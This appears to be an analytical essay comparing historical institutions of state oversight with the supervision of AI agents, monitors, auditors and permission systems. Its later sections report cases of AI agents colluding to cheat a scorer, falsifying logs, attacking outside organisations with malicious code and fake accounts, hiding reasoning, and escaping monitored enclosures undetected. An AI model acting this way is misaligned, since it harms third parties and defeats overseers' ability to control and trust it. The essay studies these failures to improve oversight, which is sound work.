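*The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024), published in *AI & Society*, argues that superintelligence has a historical precedent in the state, contrary to a common assumption. States already combine many different minds to do things no individual could. They have principal-agent problems, and they also show what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The article therefore draws on political philosophy for solutions. Checks and balances, and Hannah Arendt's idea of legitimacy, help explain how the preferences of a state's members limit what it does, and something similar might limit an AI system made of many parts. But the article also warns that computers could reduce the number of people involved in a state's decisions, and that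 rivalry between states encourages the development of dangerous AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) helps explain why the number of people matters. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Even Korea's King Yeonsangun, who had silenced his critics, lost his throne when soldiers turned against him. An AI system has a comparable restraint only if its parts can withhold cooperation and sometimes have different reasons for doing so, because a thousand copies of one model might all cooperate or all refuse.

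Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, questions whether theories of government apply to superintelligence. These theories assume that the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds, so that citizens can follow the reasons for a decision and recognise an abuse. Rost sets six tests for a superintelligence with a limited role in government: its legitimacy, its accountability, people's ability to correct it or shut it down, their ability to contest its power, the containment of its powers within limits, and the arrangement's ability to survive stress. Rost finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might solve two of these, by limiting the superintelligence's powers and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two require new political theory, because nobody has explained how a ruler can justify itself to people who cannot understand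 its reasons, or how they could avoid domination by something permanently more capable than they are.

Rost also argues that separate checks would start to fail together, because they all depend on the same human ability to follow what the superintelligence is doing. If a court, an auditor and a legislature all rely on one explanation that none of them can check, they are no more independent than Mughal reporters who had agreed on a story. The Ming dynasty's checks failed together in this way in 1624. It had censors, supervising secretaries and grand secretaries, but the emperor heard Yang Lian's charges against Wei Zhongxian only as a eunuch chose to read them aloud.

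The six tests are demanding, since a proposal that fails any one is ruled out, and Rost accepts that existing institutions do not pass them all perfectly. Supervisors have also never needed to match the people they watched in every respect, because counting the grain in a storehouse takes less ability than governing a province. The argument is therefore strongest where nobody can check even the result of a decision, and weaker for an AI agent whose work produces something that can be counted.

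### Can software be a *wakil*?

Writers on Islamic law ask whether an AI system can be a *wakil*, the agent in a contract of agency. The debate centers on legal capacity, which the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 261 (6/26) The Effect of psychological Illness on Legal aptitude* (2025) defines as a person's competence to bear rights and obligations and to act validly. Sitiris and Busari (2024), in *The legal capacity (al-ahliyyah) of artificial intelligence from an Islamic jurisprudential perspective*, argue that AI lacks reason and moral accountability in the sense the law requires, so it cannot enter a contract of agency on its own.

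Harman, Zainal and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Digital Wakil*, accept this but think software can still perform an agent's role. One example is an automated adviser that chooses investments for customers and excludes businesses that Islamic law forbids. They want human supervision, a process that outsiders can examine, regular audits by qualified scholars, and tasks that need as little interpretation as possible. They review other people's work and do not test whether any existing adviser meets these conditions.

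In *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026) compare AI to a slave whose master has authorised him to trade. The slave could make binding contracts, but in their account the master answered for the debts. Similarly, a program's code would set the limits of its authority, and its user would be bound by what it did within those limits. AXA's Fizzy insurance worked on fixed conditions of this kind, automatically paying passengers whose flights were at least two hours late. Saparwadi and colleagues also cite the maxim that whoever profits from something must bear its losses, and suggest guarantees and mutual insurance where several companies share the profit.

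Their comparison works less well when an AI agent exceeds its authority. A human agent who overpaid for a horse had to keep it or make up the difference, depending on the school of law. Software has no money, so somebody else must pay. Saparwadi and colleagues suggest the principal may not be liable if the program broke its coded limits, for instance because of hacking, but elsewhere they say an owner is liable for all the losses his property causes. A seller who dealt with the hacked program in good faith would get nothing from the principal under the first rule and full compensation under the second.

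The law of slavery may not help such a seller much either. Hanafi jurists generally let creditors have the slave sold to pay his trading debts, so the master could lose the slave and his stock but keep the rest of his wealth. An AI company could cite that rule to argue that it should never owe more than its software is worth.

Some writers would rather give AI a legal status of its own. *The Legal Effects and Implications of Granting Legal Personality to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on Iranian and European law, favours a limited legal personality. Companies are the obvious precedent, since they can own property and creditors can sue them. Saparwadi and colleagues object that people could use such a status to avoid responsibility, which is a reasonable concern unless the law makes each AI system hold enough money to cover its losses. These rules mostly decide who pays after somebody has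 noticed a loss, and noticing it can be difficult, as it was for merchants who stayed at home and relied on human agents.

### The Mamluk coup

*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a humorous online essay, compares an AI takeover with the 1250 coup in Egypt. Mamluks were slave soldiers. Muslim rulers bought them as boys, converted them to Islam and trained them for ten to fifteen years, then freed them and gave them income from land. A Mamluk's sons could not become Mamluks, and his land went back to the state when he died, which made it hard for a family to build power.

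Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who was afraid of his relatives, bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. When he died during a French crusade in 1249, his widow and a eunuch concealed his death and ran the state with the Mamluk commanders, whose troops defeated the crusaders. The sultan's son Turanshah then arrived and threatened to purge the senior Mamluks, and they killed him on 2 May 1250. Mamluks ruled Egypt for 267 years. Within decades they also controlled the purchase and training of new Mamluks, and the essay compares this to AI systems that can copy and adapt themselves.

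The essay concludes that servants who start out loyal may not stay loyal, and that they can take over without superhuman intelligence if they are good at their jobs and act together in a crisis. The first conclusion is doubtful as an account of 1250. The soldiers seem to have been loyal to the man who bought and raised them until he died. That loyalty did not pass to Turanshah, who inherited them but had not trained them and was favouring his own followers. The conclusion about acting together is stronger, because the old safeguards prevented a Mamluk from enriching his sons but did nothing to stop a thousand comrades from joining forces.

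A single coup does not show how often such arrangements fail. Turkish soldiers killed the caliph al-Muhtadi in 870 but left his dynasty on the throne. The Ottoman janissaries, who also began as slave soldiers, deposed several sultans without replacing the ruling family. It is easy to see why armed men would kill a ruler who threatened them, but people disagree about whether an AI system would develop a comparable motive. The coup does not help settle that question, which is the one people most want answered about AI.

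### The Chancellor Trap

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison with Chinese officials. Niu worries more about routine paperwork than about coups, arguing that people can keep the formal right to decide while real power passes to whoever or whatever selects their documents, drafts their decisions and measures their success. In imperial China this was a chancellor, a eunuch or a secretary, and in a modern ministry it may be a set of AI tools. Power can shift this way without anyone seizing it, because people come to depend on well-written drafts that take a moment to approve but may take days to check against the records.

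In the first of Niu's three cases, Zhao Gao called a deer a horse and made it dangerous to tell the truth. The modern counterpart is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second scores highly. If people prefer agreement to correction, the first model learns to agree. Researchers have found models endorsing users' mistaken opinions. Niu predicts that a model's answers will depend more on how a question is worded than on the facts.

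Such flattery is a real problem, but the Second Emperor's punishment of the messenger who reported a rebellion is a closer parallel than the deer, which Zhao Gao used to look for enemies. The emperor ruined the information he received, as people do when they reward a model for pleasing them. A company therefore cannot solve the problem by removing a treacherous minister and has to change what it rewards.

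Niu's second case is the later Tang. After An Lushan's rebellion, the emperors needed to send military orders faster than the regular ministries could manage, so they used palace eunuchs. The eunuchs, called commissioners for privy affairs, started as messengers but came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could influence him without forging anything, for example by showing him a report of famine only after he had approved a campaign.

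Niu compares the eunuchs with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents, ranks them by similarity to the user's question, and passes the top few to a language model, which writes the answer. The user does not see what the software left out. A eunuch could leave things out to advance his career, a motive that a ranking program lacks. The program's omissions may also be easier to find, since an engineer can repeat the search and read the whole list, whereas nobody could rerun events at the Tang court to see what the eunuchs had left out.

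Niu's modern example is only loosely comparable. The Dutch tax authority used software to flag childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent, treating dual nationality as one sign of risk, and wrongly pursued thousands of families. The software selected people rather than documents, and the damage was so severe partly because officials demanded large repayments over small errors.

The last case is the Ming draft rescript, a suggested reply that an emperor could approve much more easily than he could write his own. Niu compares it with *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The brief looked convincing, and checking it meant looking up every case. The airline's lawyers did this, could not find the invented cases and told the judge. Ming emperors had no opposing side to check the drafts they received. Even so, the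 drafts served the early emperors well, because those emperors worked closely with their grand secretaries.

### Fewer incidents on record

Niu looks for evidence of hidden failures in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. The number of incidents comes from the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported failures and controversies. A United Nations index, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how advanced each government's online services are. Niu compares each country with itself over time, allows for a general trend, and uses the previous year's index.

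| Outcome | Coefficient on online services | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident recorded that year | -1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| The same, logit model | -6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Rate of incidents per million people | -0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |

The first row means that when a country's index rose by 0.1, its chance of having any recorded incident the next year was about ten percentage points lower. This result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The logit result is significant at the 5 per cent level, but that model can use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others, which is too few for the usual standard errors to be reliable. The rate of incidents shows no clear relationship with online services. Niu describes the row for this rate as covering years in which an incident occurred, but it has the same 80 observations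 as the first row, so it seems to include years without incidents too.

Even a much stronger result could not show that governments were hiding failures. Suppose one government's AI systems make 100 serious errors a year and 90 stay out of the news, while another government's systems make ten and the public hears about all of them. Both countries would have ten incidents on record. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule out that more capable states are simply safer, but points to the Dutch scandal and to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated and often mistaken debt notices to welfare recipients. Both countries scored highly for digital government, and both systems did harm for a long time before the public understood it. These examples show that a country with few recorded incidents can still have systems that do serious harm, but not how often this happens, because a system that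 works well never leads to a public inquiry.

The data also fit the theory poorly because the outcome is any AI incident in the country, including a driverless car crash or a private company's faulty chatbot. Better online government services, such as tax forms, would be unlikely to keep these incidents out of the news. The United Nations also publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain fewer separate changes than one would expect from that number.

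Olken faced a similar problem with village accounts on Java and solved it by having holes dug in the roads to estimate the materials used. A comparable study of AI would have outsiders re-examine a random sample of automated decisions in each country, whether or not anyone had complained.

### Niu's four remedies

Niu does not expect better training alone to solve the problem, because nobody can see whether a model really shares its user's aims. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, likewise argue that alignment is no longer a property of a single model and depends on the setting in which it works. Niu proposes four changes to that setting:

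1. For important decisions, the system should record which documents it found but left out, or cut short, and why.
2. Before approving a high-stakes draft, the person responsible should have to wait, and then examine the sources, ask for more evidence or write down a reason.
3. A safety team that does not depend on the product team should have the power to stop a release.
4. Each important draft should come with a critique or an opposing case, and the decision-maker's answer should go on record.

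Companies in a competitive market have little reason to slow themselves down, so Niu wants governments to require the delays through regulation and their own purchasing rules.

Niu does not test any of these remedies, and the older institutions suggest how they might fail. A list of excluded documents would reveal a report that the software ranked too low, but not one that nobody dared to write. Emperor Xuanzong did not know about the flood of 754 mostly because officials were afraid to report it. A compulsory wait would help only if people used the time to read.

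The safety team is a more promising idea, but Niu wants it to prove its independence with a record of releases it has delayed or blocked. Song censors also had to show results, and this pressure led to an impeachment over a hair in the emperor's food. A safety team could build its record by delaying minor updates while approving the release that mattered most to the company. Compulsory critiques encourage token objections too, and if one model writes both the draft and the critique, it may make the same mistake in both.

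### Choosing an analogy

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an online essay, pairs thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong with cases where a similar pattern has caused serious harm. The pairings make the dangers easier to imagine, but the essay collects harmful cases by design, so it cannot show how common they are. Someone with the opposite view could list thirteen frightening inventions that turned out well.

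A single case can support opposite conclusions. In its epilogue, *al-Mamluk Takeover* calls the coup in which the Mamluks killed Sultan Turanshah "a civilizational upgrade", noting that they defeated the Mongols in 1260 and made Cairo one of the richest cities of the medieval world.

The best reply is to look to history for mechanisms instead of verdicts. Niu calls the Chinese record "a mechanism template" and not a moral fable. A mechanism works only under certain conditions, and people can check whether an AI system meets them. They can also test some mechanisms directly on AI systems. For example, Niu's prediction about the wording of questions would be worth testing even without the historical case of Zhao Gao.

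Islamic jurists use a strict form of this reasoning, called *qiyas*. To extend a ruling from an old case to a new one, a jurist must name the feature that explains the ruling and show that the new case has it too. Saparwadi and colleagues describe three grades of *qiyas*. The feature may be stronger in the new case, as when jurists reason from the ban on speaking rudely to one's parents to a ban on hitting them. It may be equally strong, as when they extend the ban on wrongly consuming an orphan's property to burning it. Or it may be weaker, as when they extend the ban on wine to a milder drink such as beer.

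The same discipline would rule out some comparisons between officials and AI. Ming drafts tended to become decisions because approving a draft was easier than writing another, and the same is true for a person reading an AI system's draft. Han inspectors worked hard because they hoped to govern a commandery. No one has shown that an AI agent has any such hope, so the inspectors' hard work is not a basis for predicting how an agent will behave.

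Jurists can still disagree about which feature matters and how strong it is. Saparwadi and colleagues grade their own comparison with the slave as equal in one passage and weaker in another, where they note that a slave has reason and an AI system does not. But because they name the feature, readers can see what the disagreement is about.

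## Independent supervision of AI agents

In 2026 the usual supervisor of an AI agent is another AI system. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced model reads another model's actions and the text in which it plans them, so that the agent can be stopped before it does harm. A person or AI system that does this job is called a *monitor*. The company that built the agent often runs the monitor too, so people outside the company may want to know how well it supervises its own products.

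Supervising an AI agent is a different problem from supervising an AI company. Companies consist of people with salaries, careers and reputations, so most of what rulers learned about watching officials still applies to them. An AI agent has none of these, but investigators can read everything it wrote and rerun it from the moment before it went wrong, which no emperor could do with a governor.

Much of the current evidence comes from two incidents in July 2026. In the first, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises, each in its own isolated environment. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised shared message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning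 and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

The second incident happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI) itself, which had given agents a hacking exercise with access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

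### Who hires the auditor

Song emperors kept chief councillors from choosing censors, and the Gujarat experiment found that auditors became more accurate when someone other than the factory chose and paid them. On 3 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire their own external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

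The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories used to. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the auditors and check a sample of their work. This needs no new technology, and it is still worth doing because auditors want to be hired again. However, random assignment would achieve less with six companies and a few qualified auditors than it did with hundreds of factories. Someone must also be able to act on an auditor's report. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but a nonbinding accord gives nobody such power over an AI company.

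Refusing payment does not make an investigator fully independent either. METR took no money from OpenAI, but it needed OpenAI's permission to see anything. Three investigators worked on the company's premises for six days in total, according to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI chose the questions, and the agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone or whether the planned repairs were adequate. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. An investigator who hopes to be let in again has a reason to be tactful, like a Han inspector who hoped to join the administrators he was inspecting. METR's published findings were still unflattering to OpenAI.

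AISI gets its money from the government, but it too depends on companies to share models before release. In July it had a conflict of interest because its own test had gone wrong. It shared the transcripts, which record the agents' actions step by step, with METR for an independent review.

### What an AI agent can lose

The simple model of deterrence, which relies on what an official stands to lose, does not fit the agents in the OpenAI incident well. Some agents recruited others to end their own runs so that the group could learn how the exercise was scored. An official who resigned to help his colleagues, by contrast, would expect something in return.

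The threat of a penalty may have made matters worse. The agents wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had clearly obtained an answer by cheating. One agent that had seen an improper answer later organised much of the cheating and was particularly interested in tampering with the logs. Qing prefects who had guaranteed the granary accounts had a similar reason to hide a deficit they had missed.

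Collusion was also easier than it had been among officials, who had to agree on a bribe. More than 50 agents had posted on the board within a few hours of the first message. They had the same kind of task and helped each other without payment, so a supervisor could not deter them by making bribes more expensive.

Greenblatt reports that these agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They were not motivated by greed. Developers decide what to score, which gives them more control over an agent's motives than any emperor had over a magistrate's, but they can misuse this control unintentionally. The agent that set up the board had concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately, much as an underpaid Qing magistrate could not cover the expenses of his office from his legal salary.

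### Direct channels and edited summaries

A direct channel kept reports away from the people they were about. A similar channel is easy to build for an AI monitor, because the monitor's alarms can go straight to a person through a system the agent cannot reach. Deciding what an outside supervisor gets to read is harder.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how much of this reasoning developers show to customers. Anthropic has settings for the full text, a summary written by a model, or neither. OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its reasoning models' thinking and treats this restriction as a safety measure. Google shows the full text in one of its consoles but not through the interface that programmers use. A business that supervises an agent from summaries depends on the developer's model to include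 the worst parts of the reasoning. The Tianqi emperor depended in the same way on the eunuch who read Yang Lian's charges aloud to him. AISI and METR could read the full reasoning of the agents they studied only because the companies agreed.

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials about how their agencies supervise digital projects for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Data protection and security units often stood outside the ordinary hierarchy and could veto a project, so they had the kind of independence that many censors lacked. But they usually got involved only when a project team consulted them about a specific event, such as the use of a new kind of data, and they rarely monitored a system after approving it. Relations between the units and project teams were often adversarial, and some teams reduced a project's scope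 before submitting it for review.

Six interviews in one country are thin evidence, especially as everyone interviewed had taken the same course on AI, but the EU's AI Act seems to have a similar weakness. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that intermittent oversight does not give regulators suitable tools for supervising agents. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine for a month. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it kept selling metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who asked. An inspector who approved the machine on the first day would have seen little wrong, because the trouble came from many small decisions over several weeks.

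### Monitors built from the same model

The Mughals sent several reporters to one province because the governor would find it harder to win them all over. A company can cheaply run a hundred monitors on an AI agent, but the monitors may all make the same mistakes.

Suppose a monitor misses one case of misconduct in ten. Two monitors that make unrelated mistakes will both miss only one case in a hundred. Now suppose that half of the first monitor's misses come from a blind spot in its underlying model. Every copy of that monitor will miss those cases, which are one in twenty of the total, even if a company runs a hundred copies. The extra copies would still help catch careless errors, but the company could easily mistake a hundred approvals for strong evidence that there was no misconduct.

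In METR's investigation, for example, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and very little time, so they used AI systems to read them. They relied mostly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been responsible for roughly 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. According to the full report, the AI system summarising this transcript did not make it clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second AI system, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had perhaps been too severe, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan. The investigators found no evidence that either system was misleading them on purpose. Two AI readers can arrive at the same lenient account without the meeting that two Mughal reporters needed to agree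 on a story.

Using another company's model as a monitor should help, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) asked models from Anthropic and OpenAI whether the person Mythos 5 had attacked was real. Every model it reported on gave some reasons that did not support its answer. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 kinds of invalid reason listed in the paper favoured the conclusion that the victim was simulated. If monitors err in the same direction, taking a vote among them does not cancel out their errors.

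Companies can at least measure the overlap between two monitors' failures by planting examples of misconduct in ordinary work and counting how many both miss. A Mughal emperor would have had to stage crimes in his provinces to run the same test.

### Rotation

Ming inspectors and Gujarat's auditors had to move on after a fixed time. Such rotation limits friendships and private bargains, and it should do the same for people who audit AI companies. Financial auditors already work under similar rules. In the United States, the partner leading a listed company's audit must step down from it after five years. But a new auditor has to learn how a complicated company works, and there are few experienced AI auditors to rotate. Auditors may also want jobs at the companies they audit, which rotation doesn't prevent.

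Rotating AI monitors does little good if each new monitor is a copy of the last. A new copy has no existing ties to the agents, but it will assess a transcript in much the same way as its predecessor. Switching to a different model is closer to what rotation achieved under the Ming.

Replacing an agent may not provide a clean start either. Models can hold only so much text at once, so on a long task an agent periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. If the summary contains a mistaken belief or a plan to cheat, any agent that continues from it inherits the problem. In the OpenAI incident, the agent that started the message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. An agent's notes can provide the same continuity as the veteran clerks in Japanese ministries.

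### Accusing early and checking later

The old objection to accusations based on hearsay, that they ruined innocent people, is much weaker for AI agents. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor's warning can trigger automatic safeguards or human review. If the warning was false, the company can restart the agent, which has no rank or reputation to lose. Companies can therefore accuse agents on slight evidence, as long as someone else establishes the facts.

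Fact-finding takes the most work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. A person who spent five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed nearly 400 years of full-time work. The Qing emperor could send three investigators to a province, but only another AI system can read this many transcripts, so the problem of shared blind spots returns at the second stage.

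Anthropic had found three of the incidents in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, exposed the omission in August. The missing set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

A monitor must also resist the agent's excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident at the company, because the agent's faulty reasoning would have made its actions look justified. It would be better for the first monitor to report that an agent is attacking somebody's software, regardless of the agent's stated reasons, and for a later reviewer to decide whether the target was part of the exercise. Qing investigators similarly separated fact-finding from judgment, though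 they often got the facts wrong.

Independent supervision is harder when agents act quickly. The agents at OpenAI found a general method of cheating within four hours. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it, after an unusual flow of data leaving its systems alerted its security team. That alarm did not depend on anyone reading or believing the agent's reasoning, just as inspectors who counted the grain in a storehouse did not have to rely on the magistrate's report.

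### Staff who report on their company

Human accusers need protection that AI monitors do not. Employees often know about dangers that no auditor has been told to look for, and they can lose their income for mentioning them. The threat of dismissal does not deter an AI monitor, although a company can retrain or replace one whose warnings it finds inconvenient.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements the next month, OpenAI stopped enforcing them and let former staff keep their shares. Being willing to give up so much money made his warning more believable, as the risk to his life did for the postmaster of Khurasan. But the postmaster stayed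 in his post and could report again the next day, while someone who resigns can give one well-informed warning before his knowledge goes out of date.

The law has begun to protect employees who report dangers while staying in their jobs. A California act that took effect in January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, the federal government or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person who reported every month on their response. The company does not have to show a report to a director it accuses, so this channel can work as a limited form of direct channel that bypasses the accused.

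The protection is narrow, covering only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The act's definition of catastrophe starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. An engineer who notices that some agents are leaving each other messages may work on another team and not know whether it will matter. Other California law protects employees who report illegal acts, but strange behaviour by an AI agent is not necessarily illegal. The censors' right to report rumours was meant for early signs like this. Employees could have a similar right to report such signs confidentially to a public body. The body would investigate before naming anybody, so a false rumour would do a company much less harm than it did to Ouyang Xiu.

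### Records beyond the agent's reach

Joseon's annals could restrain a king because he could not read or rewrite them. A company can keep a far more complete record of an AI agent, including every command it runs and every word it writes, but the agents at OpenAI tried to interfere with this record. In over 7 per cent of the transcripts METR and Redwood studied, agents had falsified some of the recorded results, in what looked like obvious tests of the technique. They also changed some logs they could reach, but the investigators did not see any agent succeed in altering the master copy. The evidence covers a single week, but it supports the old rule that the party under supervision should not hold the only copy of the record.

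The agents could not reach the master copy, but OpenAI could. When OpenAI itself is under supervision, it is in the same position as Japan's Finance Ministry, which rewrote its own approval documents in 2017. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. Full transcripts may contain trade secrets or private information, which is a fair reason not to publish them. As a compromise in their parallel investigations of the July incident, AISI and Anthropic each had a few researchers read the complete transcripts while a larger group worked from redacted versions.

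Overseers may have a complete record of what an agent did and still learn little about why. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's report of 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told.

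Another test asked models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, and AISI had switched off the model's usual safeguards. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, escaped undetected in 32 per cent. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, so watching actions alone still has some value.

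A Japanese official who settled a proposal in private conversation left a tidy file that explained very little, and an AI agent that does more of its reasoning without writing it down will leave a similar file. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose how well outsiders can follow their models' reasoning, and quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra was substantially worse in this respect than its predecessors. Supervisors could use these disclosures to judge how far to trust an agent's file, although the disclosures would not supply the missing reasons.

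### Running the agent again

Järviniemi and colleagues repeatedly tested Mythos 5 under varied conditions to find out whether it had attacked a real person because it sincerely believed that person was part of the exercise. Emperor Xuanzong could not test the eunuch Fu Qiulin this way, by sending him back to An Lushan's camp repeatedly with a different bribe each time to learn what it took to corrupt him.

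They went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had it summarise its work. They then inserted into the summary as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the agent continue from there, with another AI system inventing realistic responses so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they simply asked the agent about the situation.

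After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would hurt a real person. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. An honest mistake about the facts therefore cannot explain its behaviour, since it kept attacking even when it answered correctly. The researchers think its reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task.

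They put other models in the same position and found a similar gap between words and conduct in five of them. To see how common the behaviour was, they also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
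| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult. Similarly, a supervisor who only counted thefts could not tell an honest magistrate from one who left the silver alone because he could not open the vault.

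An agent can also behave differently because it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of the re-run of the July incident. The newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also reasoned much more often that somebody might be testing their alignment, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. Korean kings faced the same uncertainty when county magistrates knew an inspector was coming, and they dealt with it by sending inspectors in disguise. A test is harder to disguise from an agent that examines every response for signs of forgery. The study also relies heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasons, which nobody can check independently.

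Investigators can re-run an agent only if someone keeps the model and lets them use it. METR and Redwood could not do this for the Hugging Face attack. An internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of it, and after the incident the company deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to research. The investigators could read what the model had done, but they could not test whether it would have done the same given different facts.

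## Human approval of what AI agents do

An investigator can rerun an AI agent to find out why it did harm, but only after the harm has happened. To prevent harm, many products require the agent to get a person's permission before it takes certain actions, which is a kind of countersignature.

### How an agent asks for permission

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the default setup for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent works inside a sandbox, an area of the computer with enforced limits, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands without asking. To do anything outside the sandbox, such as fetching something from the internet, it must stop and ask the user. The user can refuse, approve the action once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, as OpenAI's *Running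 Codex safely* explains. Users can also write standing rules, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had used them to allow every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started by default in "auto mode", in which a monitor decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may always read files, and may edit files inside the project because the user can review the changes later. The monitor checks most other actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these might mislead it into a bad decision. If the monitor blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the user has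 to decide again.

People can disagree about what permission given in advance covers. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a human agent whose principal tells him to send a document by overnight mail. The law lets him choose the courier because he can reasonably infer that he has the authority. Anthropic's monitor is meant to interpret permission more narrowly. Under its rules, a request to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program, does not authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server.

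### What users do with the requests

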